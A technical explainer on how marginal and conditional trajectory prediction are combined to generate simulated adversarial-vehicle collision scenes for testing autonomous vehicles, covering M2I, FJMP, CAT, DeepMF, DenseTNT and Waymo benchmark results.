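# Marginal and conditional trajectory prediction for finding collisions between an adversarial vehicle and an autonomous vehicle

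## The problem and the basic terms

Much of the testing and training of autonomous vehicles takes place in simulation, on recordings of real traffic. Some methods turn these recordings into dangerous scenes. They predict several trajectories for a nearby vehicle, predict how the autonomous vehicle would respond to each, and score each pair of trajectories for a collision. With the roles reversed, an autonomous vehicle can use the same calculation to estimate how another driver would react to its own plan.

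We can define the basic terms with an example in which two cars travel in the same direction on a two-lane road. The car on the right is the autonomous vehicle being tested, usually called the *ego vehicle*. The car on the left is half a length ahead. Over the next few seconds, it may go straight, cut in gently or cut in hard, while the ego vehicle may keep its speed, brake or swerve. Most of these nine combinations end without contact, but a hard cut-in while the ego vehicle keeps its speed probably causes a collision.

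A *trajectory* gives a vehicle's position, and usually its heading, at a series of times, for instance every tenth of a second. The timing matters as much as the shape of the path, because two cars can cross the same patch of road a second apart without colliding. A *candidate trajectory* is one of the left-hand car's options written out in this way, with a probability attached. Prediction models usually produce more than three candidates.

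The *adversary* is the vehicle whose trajectory the tester chooses so as to endanger the ego vehicle. Many papers say "opponent" instead. Neither word implies malice. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which later sections examine, shows several recorded scenes next to their altered versions. In one altered version, a car that changed lanes gently in the recording does so suddenly. In another, a car on the highway brakes hard because of a malfunction.

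Every forecast starts from the *scene context*, written X, which consists of the map and the recorded motion of all vehicles up to the present. Y is a future trajectory, and P(Y | X) is the probability of that trajectory given the context. When Y is the future of one vehicle and the model's only input is X, the forecast is a *marginal prediction*. A marginal prediction for the left-hand car can take full account of the ego vehicle's current position and speed, but it has no information about what the ego vehicle will do next.

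A *conditional prediction* adds a specified future of another vehicle to the right of the bar. For example, it can give the probability that the ego vehicle brakes if the left-hand car cuts in hard, or if that car goes straight. The model and the scene are the same in both cases, but the probabilities should differ. A *joint prediction* puts both vehicles' futures to the left of the bar and assigns a probability to each combination, here the nine pairs. A gentle cut-in with light braking would get a high probability, and a hard cut-in with unchanged speed a low one.

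Combining two vehicles' marginal forecasts does not produce a joint forecast. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro et al., 2025) gives the example of two vehicles at an intersection whose forecasts are each reasonable alone but together send both cars across at the same time. An autonomous vehicle that plans on such a forecast may brake far too hard, drive timidly, or choose an unsafe plan. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a constraint between the predicted futures. Forecasts made separately from a shared context reflect that context but may be inconsistent with each other, whereas a joint model can pair one driver who yields with another who proceeds.

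Pairs of marginal forecasts that collide are easy to find, but many of these collisions would never happen because the ego vehicle would see the other car coming and slow down. Finding a crash that the ego vehicle would fail to avoid requires an estimate of how it responds to the other car, which conditional prediction provides.

### Why testers have to produce the crashes

Recordings of real traffic contain many lane changes but hardly any crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a benchmark of 3.91 crashes with a reported injury per million miles for human drivers in the areas it serves, after correcting for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Its benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 0.23 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a similar rate from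 an independent study, 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, though the two figures may use different definitions of a crash.

At those rates, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the collection of recorded scenes that the main systems in this field share, would contain very few injury crashes. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that it holds 574 hours of driving. At 25 miles an hour, the recording cars would have covered some 14,000 miles, with about a one-in-twenty chance of an injury crash. Even if every road user they tracked in the surrounding traffic were a moving car, the same rough arithmetic gives only one or two injury crashes in more than 100,000 scenes.

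Driving more miles is a slow way to evaluate an autonomous vehicle's safety. Liu and Feng (2024) wrote in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that doing so in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they called impractical. Waymo's cars have since reached that scale, driving 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. That much driving can measure how safe a system has been, but it is much less useful for quickly testing how a software change affects the response to another vehicle cutting in sharply.

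The rarity of dangerous events also makes training harder. A neural network learns from batches of examples, and if almost no example in a batch contains danger, the batch carries almost no information about how to avoid it. The few dangerous examples that appear then change the network erratically. Liu and Feng show that, under simplifying assumptions, the noise in the learning signal grows exponentially with the rarity of the critical events, measured in powers of ten. They add that a safer vehicle meets fewer critical events and so has less to learn from.

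Testers can write dangerous scenes by hand, by packing a simulated road with traffic or programming the surrounding cars to behave unpredictably. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepMF*, the second system that later sections examine, object that this takes careful manual tuning and that the resulting cars may not drive as people do. They note that recorded scenes show human driving but that sudden cut-ins are "exceedingly rare." They therefore combine the two approaches by keeping the real road, the real traffic and the real first second of motion, and changing what one vehicle does afterwards.

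This compromise limits the tester to the vehicles already in the scene. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, point out that unless the chosen vehicle is already close enough to reach the ego vehicle, altering its path produces either absurdly aggressive driving or no danger at all. They instead insert a new vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle and work backwards to find how it could have got there. Their method doesn't depend on which vehicles were nearby, but it requires deciding in advance where and when a plausible crash would occur. Altering an existing vehicle's path doesn't require this, because the search over trajectories determines where and when the crash occurs.

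### Two questions, one procedure

Which vehicle's future is conditional depends on the purpose of the prediction. A tester looks for moves by the other vehicle that would endanger the driving system. The adversary's future then comes from a marginal prediction, and the ego vehicle's future is predicted conditional on it. An autonomous vehicle on the road instead needs to predict how another driver would react to its plan. The ego vehicle's future is then given by that plan, and the other driver's future is predicted conditional on it.

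Forecasting how surrounding vehicles respond to the ego vehicle's candidate trajectories is well established, and *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists Precog and PiP among the models that attempt it. The paper's own method needs only a rough version of the future it conditions on, such as "turning left," which an observer can infer from a turn signal. Conditional prediction can therefore be used for cars whose exact plans are unknown.

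A tester who overestimates the danger of a scenario wastes a simulation, but an autonomous vehicle that wrongly expects another vehicle to make room may hit it.

A method for finding collisions first uses the scene context to predict several candidate trajectories for the adversary, each with a probability. For each candidate, it predicts the ego vehicle's response in the same form. It then checks every pair of adversary and ego trajectories for a moment when the two vehicles' outlines overlap, and chooses an adversary trajectory based on both its predicted probability and how likely it is to end in a crash. CAT and DeepMF both broadly follow these steps, but they differ in several ways, including where they get the ego vehicle's response.

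Probability has to count because the best choice might otherwise be a car that veers across the road in a way no human driver would, and the ego vehicle's failure to avoid it would reveal very little. The crash has to count too, since on probability alone the left-hand car would go straight, as it did in the recording.

The chosen trajectory does not guarantee a crash, because the calculation uses a forecast of the ego vehicle's response. In the simulation, the adversary follows its chosen trajectory while a separate program drives the ego vehicle, and that program may brake earlier than forecast. Researchers therefore run each generated scene and measure the share in which the ego vehicle collides, called the *attack success rate*.

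### The shared test bed

Many systems in this field use the same recordings, simulator and simple test drivers, which makes them easier to compare.

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its makers collected them in six American cities, over 1,750 kilometers of road, in 20-second segments with ten measurements a second. Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles most commonly drive straight at a constant speed, which a model can learn to predict without learning much. The makers therefore searched a far larger body of driving for events such as "agent A changed lanes at time t," and kept merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. In each of these segments, they labeled the pair of road users who interact, but not which of the two gives way.

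They cut these segments into scenes of 9.1 seconds, or 91 time steps, with about one second of history, including the present moment, and eight seconds to predict. *RetroMotion* (2025), a prediction model, uses the same division. The comparable datasets that Ettinger and colleagues list have horizons of three to six seconds. Eight seconds leaves time for a lane change to begin, provoke a reaction and lead to a collision.

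Each scene includes the state of the traffic lights and a map of lane centers, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks. It also gives each vehicle's length, width, heading and velocity. The collision check needs the length and width because it tests whether two vehicles' boxes overlap, and their center points almost never coincide even in a collision. The tracks are cleaner than what a car perceives while driving, because the labeling software ran afterwards, with no real-time limit, and could use later measurements to correct earlier ones.

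The dataset's two public prediction tasks correspond to the terms introduced above. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the marginal task requires six trajectories with likelihoods for each target vehicle, and the interactive task requires six weighted joint trajectories for a labeled pair. About three quarters of the pairs in the interactive validation scenes are two vehicles, and the rest are a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. Zhang and colleagues also use the labels for collision search. They make the road user labeled as interacting with the ego vehicle the adversary, so they don't have to choose one.

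The simulator is MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built for training driving policies, programs that turn what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and brake. It can load the maps and traffic of the Waymo scenes directly. A physics engine computes the vehicles' wheels, suspension and friction, but the images are plain because the designers gave up photographic realism for speed. A standard PC can simulate up to 300 steps a second. This was a sensible trade, since a policy that learns by trial and error needs a great many steps, but it makes the simulator better for testing a policy's decisions than its visual perception.

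MetaDrive can move the recorded traffic in two ways, and researchers use the same two approaches to drive the ego vehicle in tests. The *replay planner* repeats the ego vehicle's logged path whatever happens around it. The *IDM planner* follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. It recalculates its next move at every step, so it slows down if a car cuts in.

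A collision with the replay planner is weak evidence of danger, because the planner never reacts and so cannot avoid anything. It is useful mainly for checking that the search can steer the adversary to the right place at the right time. Anyone who knows that the replay planner is driving the ego vehicle also doesn't need the conditional prediction, since the ego vehicle follows the same logged path whichever of the three moves the left-hand car makes. The IDM planner has a chance to escape, but its formula is built around the car in front and may respond late to one arriving from the side. Because both planners are far from a modern driving system, Zhang and colleagues also test against a third driver, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes.

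## Splitting a joint prediction into a marginal and a conditional one

A marginal predictor can forecast each car in the two-lane example correctly, yet multiplying its forecasts can give the wrong probability for a pair of actions. Suppose the left-hand car goes straight with probability 0.70, cuts in gently with probability 0.25 and cuts in hard with probability 0.05. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps its speed 95% of the time if the other car goes straight, 40% of the time after a gentle cut-in and 10% of the time after a hard one. Overall, the ego vehicle keeps its speed with probability 0.77, which is what a good marginal predictor would output. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the dangerous pair, a hard cut-in with unchanged speed, a probability of 0.05 × 0.77, or about 3.9%. The true probability is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so the product overstates it almost eightfold.

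Deleting the pairs of forecasts that collide removes only the most obvious errors. A driver who turns left near another car usually slows down to leave a gap, but two separate forecasts may show the car turning at full speed and just passing clear. A collision check would accept that pair even though few people drive that way. Someone searching for collisions can't delete the colliding pairs, because those are what they want to find, so the probabilities of those pairs need to be right.

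Predicting both vehicles together avoids the error but multiplies the number of options. Many predictors first choose a goal, meaning a point where the vehicle might end up, and then fill in the path that leads there. With n goals for each vehicle, there are n × n pairs to score, so 300 goals each make 90,000 pairs. Models that start from a fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors, have the same problem. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallel ModeSeq* that 64 anchors for each of two vehicles make 4,096 joint anchors. A third vehicle would bring the total to 262,144.

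A basic rule of probability offers a cheaper route:

P(Y1, Y2 | X) = P(Y1 | X) · P(Y2 | Y1, X)

The left side is the joint prediction for the two vehicles' futures, Y1 and Y2. The right side is a marginal prediction for vehicle 1 multiplied by a conditional prediction for vehicle 2, which gives the correct 0.05 × 0.10 in the example. A model that uses this split can score 300 goals for vehicle 1, keep the best six, and score 300 goals for vehicle 2 under each of them. This takes 2,100 scores instead of the 90,000 needed to score every pair.

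The equation is exact and holds with the vehicles in either order. P(Y1 | X) already averages over everything vehicle 2 might do, so the equation doesn't assume that vehicle 1 ignores vehicle 2. The order matters only when imperfect trained models approximate the two factors, or when someone interprets the conditional factor as one driver reacting to another.

### M2I, step by step

M2I, a prediction system from 2022, labels one vehicle in a pair the *influencer* and the other the *reactor*. It assumes that the influencer acts without regard to the reactor and that the reactor responds to the influencer. It makes a marginal prediction for the influencer and a conditional one for the reactor.

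Since the Waymo labels leave open who gives way, M2I's designers had to derive that from the recordings. Their rule takes the two recorded futures, y1 and y2, and compares every position of one vehicle with every position of the other, even at different times:

d = min over all t1, t2 of ‖y1(t1) − y2(t2)‖

If this smallest distance exceeds a threshold that depends on the vehicles' size, the rule labels the relation "none." Otherwise, it compares when each vehicle reached its closest point. The vehicle that arrived later yields and becomes the reactor, and the one that arrived earlier passes and becomes the influencer. For example, if one car crosses a spot in a junction after three seconds and another crosses it after five, the second car yields.

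The rule has to compare positions at different times because two cars that negotiate well are never close to each other at the same moment. But it depends only on the order of arrival. A driver who speeds up because another car is braking counts as the influencer, even though that driver is reacting to the other car, and in a line of traffic each car counts as reacting to the one ahead.

At run time the futures are unknown, so the rule can't be applied. M2I instead trains a *relation predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probabilities of pass, yield and none from the scene context. The system then works through these steps:

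1. It takes the most probable relation and assigns the roles of influencer and reactor.
2. A marginal predictor produces N candidate trajectories for the influencer, each with a probability.
3. For each of these candidates, a conditional predictor produces N trajectories for the reactor.
4. M2I multiplies the marginal and conditional probabilities of each of the N × N pairs and keeps the six most probable pairs.

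If the relation is "none," M2I uses the marginal predictor for both vehicles and multiplies the results, as though neither affected the other.

The conditional predictor has almost the same design as the marginal one, but its scene context also contains the influencer's future. M2I adds that future as an extra line among the lanes and past tracks, and draws it on 80 extra image layers, one for each tenth of a second over the next eight seconds. During training, the conditional predictor receives the path the influencer really took, a technique known as teacher forcing. It therefore learns how drivers responded to what happened, without being affected by errors in a predicted path.

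### What the tests found

M2I used 204,166 scenes from the Waymo dataset for training and 43,479 others for testing. Its relation predictor agreed with the rule's labels in 90.09% of cases. Replacing the predicted labels with the rule's made a 3.05% difference in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. Wrong roles therefore cause only a small part of the system's errors.

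A second experiment measured how much knowing the influencer's future improves predictions of the reactor's. It used the final error, which is the distance after eight seconds between the reactor's real position and the nearest predicted end point. The marginal predictor, which had no information about the influencer's future, had a final error of 3.45 meters. The conditional predictor, which received the influencer's true future, had a final error of 2.43 meters. Every prediction missed in 23% of scenes with the marginal predictor and 12% with the conditional one.

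With the influencer's best *predicted* future, however, the error was 3.49 meters, slightly worse than with no condition. Errors in the influencer's forecast carried over to the reactor's and cancelled the entire gain from conditioning. Teacher forcing probably contributed, because the conditional predictor was trained only on correct influencer paths and did not learn to allow for wrong ones. M2I recovers some of the benefit by predicting reactor futures for several influencer candidates and choosing among the resulting pairs.

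Inherited error is less of a problem for a collision search because the simulated adversary follows its chosen path exactly. The condition is therefore true, and the 2.43-meter figure is the more relevant of the two. But that figure comes from paths that real drivers took. A path chosen because it is dangerous may be unlike anything in the training data, and these experiments don't measure how well the conditional predictor handles such a path.

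The M2I paper also evaluates complete pairs of predictions against two baselines that share M2I's network design. For pairs of vehicles, M2I had a final error of 5.49 meters, compared with 6.26 meters for multiplied marginal forecasts and 11.31 meters for a joint predictor. The joint predictor was seriously handicapped because, to limit computation, it considered only 80 goals for each vehicle, or 6,400 pairs. SceneTransformer, which predicts both vehicles jointly through attention instead of listing goal pairs, had a lower error of 3.99 meters, though M2I ranked its predictions better, with an mAP of 0.18 against 0.11. M2I therefore did better than a joint predictor with limited computation, which is a weaker result than beating joint prediction in general. For pedestrians and cyclists, which have fewer interactions in the dataset, M2I improved little on the marginal baseline.

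The clearest evidence for the split is that it reduces predicted collisions. When M2I and both baselines were rebuilt around TNT, another goal-based predictor, the two vehicles overlapped in the most probable pair of predicted trajectories at a rate of 0.42 for multiplied marginal forecasts, 0.34 for joint prediction and 0.20 for M2I. The conditional prediction more than halved the overlap rate of the marginal forecasts without any explicit rule against collisions.

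Still, an overlap rate of 0.20 is high, because real pairs in these recordings almost never collide. Nearly all of the predicted overlaps are therefore errors, and a tester who counted each one as a discovered danger would usually be wrong. The M2I paper notes that others could vary the influencer's path to ask what-if questions in simulation, and later researchers did use the system to generate attacks.

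### From two vehicles to many

M2I handles one influencer and one reactor by listing pairs of their candidate trajectories. The number of combinations grows quickly with more vehicles, and six candidates for each of ten vehicles make more than 60 million. FJMP (Rowe, Ethier et al., 2022) extends the split between marginal and conditional prediction to whole scenes.

FJMP represents the scene as a graph with a node for each road user and an arrow from each influencer to its reactor. To label the training data, Rowe and colleagues check, for each pair of vehicles, whether one's outline at some future time overlaps the other's at the same time or a nearby one. The vehicle that reaches the first such overlap earlier is the influencer. A network then learns to predict whether each pair in the scene has an arrow and which way it points.

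The predicted arrows may form a loop. If A influences B, B influences C and C influences A, there is no vehicle to start with. FJMP finds each loop and deletes its least probable arrow until none remain. This leaves a directed acyclic graph, in which it is impossible to follow the arrows back to the starting point. The joint prediction then becomes a product with one factor for each vehicle:

P(Y | X) = ∏ P(Yi | Y_parents(i), X)

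The parents of vehicle i are the vehicles with an arrow pointing to it. A vehicle without parents gets a marginal prediction, and every other vehicle is predicted after its parents, conditioned on their predicted futures. With two vehicles and one arrow, the formula reduces to M2I's. FJMP also avoids multiplying candidates. It passes six copies of the scene through the graph in parallel, and each copy produces one complete future for all vehicles, so there are no combinations to prune.

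Rowe and colleagues compared FJMP with a version that predicts all vehicles at once from the same features. On Argoverse 2, a dataset of recorded traffic from American cities, the split lowered the final error from 1.995 to 1.963 meters, or less than 2%. For road users who interact with others, it lowered the error from 3.302 to 3.204 meters, about 3%. FJMP ranked first on the leaderboard of INTERACTION, another traffic dataset, and its predicted futures almost never contained a collision.

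These gains were consistent but small, and they added computing time. In a test on INTERACTION that supplied the correct graphs, FJMP needed 38 milliseconds per scene, compared with 10 for predicting everyone at once. M2I's labeling rule, which links any two vehicles whose paths come within the sum of their lengths, produced four times as many arrows and raised the time to 62 milliseconds, but reduced the final error only from 0.626 to 0.623 meters. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a few strong interactions. Long lines of cars remain a weakness, because the prediction for each car has to wait for the prediction for the car ahead.

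Bhattacharyya, Huang and Czarnecki (2024) used interaction labels only during training. In *SSL-Interactions*, they objected that M2I depends on its relation predictor at run time, which may add noise and scale badly. They instead trained a marginal predictor on extra tasks, such as estimating how close two vehicles will come or what type of interaction they will have, and dropped these tasks after training. This improved accuracy by up to 8% over a leading predictor in scenes with many interactions. However, the forecasts are still marginal, so they can't show how a driver would respond to a particular move.

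### Joint prediction in 2025 and 2026

M2I and FJMP are now mainly of historical interest as forecasters. The leading approach drops the influencer and reactor roles and has the network output complete scenes. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version, in which the network produces six scenes, each with a future for every vehicle. Training adds up the end-point errors of all vehicles in each scene and corrects only the scene with the smallest total. A marginal predictor would instead correct each vehicle's best candidate separately, so one car's best path might come from scene 2 and another's from scene 5, with nothing to make the two compatible. The output is always six scenes, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of vehicles.

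Researchers usually compare such models on Waymo's benchmark for pairs of road users. According to Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page, a joint future counts as correct only if the predicted positions of both road users are close to their actual positions. For fast vehicles after eight seconds, the limits are 3 meters sideways and 6 meters lengthwise, and they are half as large for the slowest. Waymo ranks entries by Soft mAP, a version of mAP that doesn't penalize a model for submitting several correct futures, and averages the scores over horizons of three, five and eight seconds.

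The last formal contest ran from March 31 to May 22, 2025. Parallel ModeSeq won it and leads the leaderboard snapshot in *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), with a Soft mAP of 0.298. The runner-up, IMPACT (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.272. IMPACT is a single model that predicts drivers' intentions, the parts of the map they will occupy and their trajectories. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, so a newer entry may have overtaken both.

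Parallel ModeSeq predicts six joint futures. Within each one, the representations of the two road users exchange information in both directions before the model predicts their paths, so the method doesn't require deciding which of them yields. The six futures are ordered, and each can use information from those before it but not those after it, which discourages the model from repeating a future it has already covered. Training rewards the earliest future that matches what happened, even if a later one is closer, so the model learns to put its best prediction first. Each pair of paths gets a single score, which is used to rank the pairs.

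Zhou and colleagues argue that the older methods, multiplying marginals and splitting into conditionals, are suboptimal because they need a hand-designed rule to choose the final set. M2I uses such a rule when it keeps the six most probable pairs. Zhou and colleagues add that the confidence scores of individual vehicles don't rank pairs reliably.

*JAM* (2025) reports scores for its own prediction model and for M2I on the same benchmark, which helps show how much prediction has improved since M2I. The scores below are averages over all road users and all three horizons, so M2I's final error is lower here than in its eight-second tests.

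| System | Final error (m) | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2I | 2.83 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RetroMotion | 2.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| IMPACT | 2.27 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 1.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The final error has fallen by 40% since M2I. The mAP column is a rougher guide, because Waymo revised its metrics in 2024. The leading model still predicts some impossible futures. In scenes with two vehicles, its most confident prediction overlaps with something in 13% of cases. M2I's 20% isn't directly comparable, since Waymo also counts overlaps with objects other than the two vehicles.

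The table doesn't prove that joint prediction itself caused the improvement, because the newer systems also have better encoders and training methods. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) uses a more controlled design. It takes a single joint forecast and removes only the information about which of the autonomous vehicle's futures goes with which future of the surrounding traffic. Every individual path and its probability stay the same, so any change in the planner's decisions must come from the lost pairing.

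Joint models now often start from marginal predictions. *JAM* first generates marginal proposals for each vehicle and then predicts the pair jointly with those proposals as input. In its tests, the second stage lowered the final error from 2.38 to 2.03 meters and added about 4 milliseconds, although the single-step version ranked its predictions less well than the marginal stage did. *SHARP* (2026) also starts with separate forecasts, places them in a common coordinate system, combines information across vehicles and alternative futures, and produces a fixed number of joint scenes. Planners have also adopted joint scenes. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) assigns a probability to each of several scenes so that the autonomous vehicle can weigh its options against complete predictions of the traffic.

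Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, start from the observation that people usually anticipate what others will do, form a plan, and then make small adjustments on the way. Their system, INTraJ, treats every driver as both planning and reacting, whereas M2I makes one vehicle plan and the other react.

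INTraJ first summarizes a vehicle's own intention from its past motion. It combines this with the predicted futures of the surrounding vehicles and produces a reference path, T_ideal, which represents the plan. Alongside this, an ordinary predictor produces a path from the full scene context, T_full. INTraJ treats the difference between the two as the reaction and adds a share of it to the plan:

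T_final = T_ideal + α · (T_full − T_ideal)

The weight α can differ for each candidate trajectory and each moment. At α = 0 the vehicle follows its plan, and at α = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction. The network could default to α = 1 everywhere, so training includes a penalty that keeps the weight varying.

On Argoverse 2, adding INTraJ to the predictor QCNet lowered the final error of its most confident forecast from 4.30 to 4.14 meters. With the stronger predictor DeMo, the error fell only from 3.74 to 3.71 meters. When Chen and colleagues removed the adjustable weight and added the whole difference, the error returned to exactly 4.30 meters, as the formula implies. The improvement therefore depends on the weight, which controls when the reaction overrides the plan. INTraJ added about 7 milliseconds to QCNet's 38.

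INTraJ also tolerates errors in the futures it conditions on, whereas such errors eliminated M2I's gain. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the predicted paths of surrounding pedestrians, the forecasts were still better than the original model's at low noise and worsened gradually as the noise increased. But INTraJ predicts one road user at a time, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it on Waymo's benchmark for pairs. Its results show that planning and reacting can be separated within one vehicle's forecast, although they are weaker evidence about how two drivers affect each other.

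None of these scores directly measures what a collision search needs. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, researchers mostly evaluate joint forecasts by their distance from what happened in the recordings, but a tester wants to know how the ego vehicle would respond to a path that the adversary didn't take. In principle, a joint model can answer this, since dividing P(Y1, Y2 | X) by P(Y1 | X) gives the conditional probability. But when a model outputs six scenes, a given adversary path will often appear in only one of them, and the division then gives the response in that scene a probability of 1. A conditional predictor can produce several responses to any path the tester specifies, each with its own probability, so the split remains useful for finding collisions even though it no longer leads in forecasting.

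## Predicting the adversary's trajectories and the ego vehicle's response to each

CAT and DeepMF split the joint prediction much as M2I does, but neither needs a relation predictor, because the adversary is always the influencer and the ego vehicle always the reactor. The tester still has to decide which surrounding vehicle should be the adversary.

### Choosing the adversary

CAT takes its adversary from the Waymo dataset's labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote a script that keeps only scenes in which the ego vehicle and one other vehicle are labeled as interacting. CAT moves the remaining vehicles only to stop them from hitting each other. Zhang and colleagues justify using a single adversary by arguing that most crashes involve two road users.

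The label takes no extra work to use, but it depends on hindsight, because Waymo found the interacting pairs by searching complete recordings, including the eight seconds that CAT then rewrites. A tester with a new recording or a simulation that is still running has no such label. The label also marks the vehicle that did interact with the ego vehicle, which isn't always the one that could do the most harm. A truck that drove steadily ahead of the ego vehicle for nine seconds may have no label, yet would be dangerous if it braked hard.

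DeepMF replaces the label with a neural network that scores every surrounding vehicle. To train it, Li and colleagues automatically label the vehicles in recorded scenes. A vehicle counts as a potential adversary if the path of its outline overlaps the path of the ego vehicle's outline, as when one follows the other, or if their centers come closer than the length of the ego vehicle, as when they drive side by side. All other vehicles are negative examples, because a distant car that cut through traffic to reach the ego vehicle would look absurd.

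These rules measure how close two vehicles' paths are, which is only a rough guide to danger. A car 100 meters behind the ego vehicle in the same lane gets a positive label if it covers those 100 meters during the recording, although it could hardly catch up in eight seconds.

Most vehicles in a scene are negative examples, so a network could get most answers right by rating every vehicle harmless. Li and colleagues counter this with *focal loss*, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies correctly:

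L = −α · (1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and α balances the two classes. The factor (1 − p)^γ concentrates training on the vehicles that the network classifies poorly. With γ = 2, a common setting, it reduces the loss 400-fold when p = 0.95, fourfold when p = 0.5, and by only 19% when p = 0.1.

The scorer uses the network VectorNet to process lanes and past tracks as chains of short line segments, and the image-recognition network VGG16 to process a picture of the traffic. Training needs complete recordings because the labels depend on them. At run time, the scorer needs only the map and a short history of each vehicle's motion, so DeepMF can start an attack at any moment in a running simulation.

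In the text of the DeepMF paper, the vehicle with the highest score becomes the adversary. In the pseudocode, the adversary is instead drawn at random, with higher-scoring vehicles more likely to be chosen, which would produce more varied attacks from the same recording. Either way, DeepMF chooses the adversary only once. It can later recompute that vehicle's trajectory, but no other vehicle takes over if the ego vehicle gets safely past.

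Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, choose the adversary with a formula that needs no training. At each time step, the formula scores every combination of a surrounding vehicle i and a collision type m, which can be rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on:

S(i, m) = w₁ · reach(i) + w₂ · geometry(i, m) + w₃ · legality(i, m)

The reach score is higher for closer vehicles. The geometry score compares a vehicle's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle with the typical arrangement for that type of collision. The legality score makes the same comparison using their positions on the lane map. In the two-lane example, the left-hand car would score high for a cut-in and low for a head-on collision. A tester can also override the formula by specifying the vehicle and the collision type.

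CCFM's formula is easy to inspect and can switch to a different adversary during a scene. However, the reach score depends only on position, so a nearby car pulling away gets the same score as one closing in.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first uses a risk formula to shortlist vehicles by how relevant they are to the ego vehicle, how uncertain their intentions are, how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. A language model, Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, then picks a type of collision, one primary adversary and up to two support vehicles, which may block the ego vehicle's escape routes but must not touch it. The model also specifies where and when the conflict should occur, but it doesn't generate trajectories.

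The support vehicles let KG-ASG create a situation that CAT can't, in which one car cuts in while another occupies the lane the ego vehicle would swerve into. The rule against contact keeps the cause of each crash clear. Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of the system, all of which produced collisions in about 93% of scenes. The primary adversary alone caused the crash, without breaking traffic rules, in 84.2% of scenes with the earliest version, 68.8% with an intermediate version that already used the trained language model, and 92.2% with the final version. The final version added explicit constraints on which vehicles may collide, so the constraints probably explain more of the improvement than the language model does.

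ADV-0, the training system presented in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), still uses the Waymo label to choose its adversary. This is reasonable for a fixed set of Waymo scenes, and it makes comparison with CAT easier because both systems attack with the same vehicle.

### How DenseTNT produces the candidates

CAT, DeepMF and ADV-0 all generate the adversary's candidate trajectories with DenseTNT, a marginal predictor, and KG-ASG uses DenseTNT or an equivalent. *DenseTNT* (Gu, Sun and Zhao, 2021) builds on the observation that most of the uncertainty about a trajectory lies in its end point. Given where a car will be in eight seconds, its path there is much less uncertain.

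The earlier predictor TNT scored a limited set of possible end points, or goals, produced from anchor points mostly along lane center lines. Each anchor point could produce only one goal, and points elsewhere in the lane had no features of their own. DenseTNT instead places a possible goal every meter on all roads and parking lots in a circle around the vehicle. The circle has a radius of 80 meters, is centered 30 meters ahead of the vehicle, and can contain thousands of goals.

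DenseTNT first encodes the map and the recent tracks as line segments, as VectorNet does. For each goal, a small network turns the coordinates into a list of features, and an attention mechanism adds information from nearby lanes and vehicles, such as the distance to the edge of the lane. Another small network turns the features into a score s, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

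P(goal i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_n exp(s_n)

During training, the target value is 1 for the goal closest to the vehicle's true final position and 0 for all other goals.

The most probable goals usually lie next to each other, so taking the top 32 could give 32 nearly identical trajectories. DenseTNT avoids this with *non-maximum suppression*. It picks the most probable goal, deletes all others within a set distance of it, and repeats with the remaining goals until it has enough.

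A final network completes a path to each chosen goal. During training, it receives the true end point and learns to reproduce the path the vehicle took to get there. For eight-second forecasts, Gu and colleagues choose goals at three, five and eight seconds in turn, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. With N goals at each stage, there are N³ sequences, and DenseTNT turns the most probable ones into trajectories.

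On the Argoverse dataset, switching from sparse to dense goals reduced the final error from 1.35 to 1.28 meters and the miss rate from 9.5% to 8.2%. DenseTNT also won Waymo's 2021 motion prediction challenge, although for 15% of vehicles none of its predictions came close enough to the true path.

CAT uses DenseTNT to generate 32 candidate trajectories and treats the probability of each one's goal as the probability of the whole trajectory. DenseTNT has a separate model for each type of road user. CAT uses only the vehicle model, so it can't make a pedestrian or a cyclist the adversary.

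### What the candidates leave out

This procedure restricts the attacks it can generate. Every goal lies on a road or in a parking lot, so no candidate ends on a sidewalk. That keeps the attacks plausible, but it also excludes a driver who loses control and leaves the road. In the settings that Gu and colleagues describe, the farthest goal is 110 meters ahead. A car that averages more than about 31 miles an hour travels farther than that in eight seconds, so the goals don't extend far enough for it.

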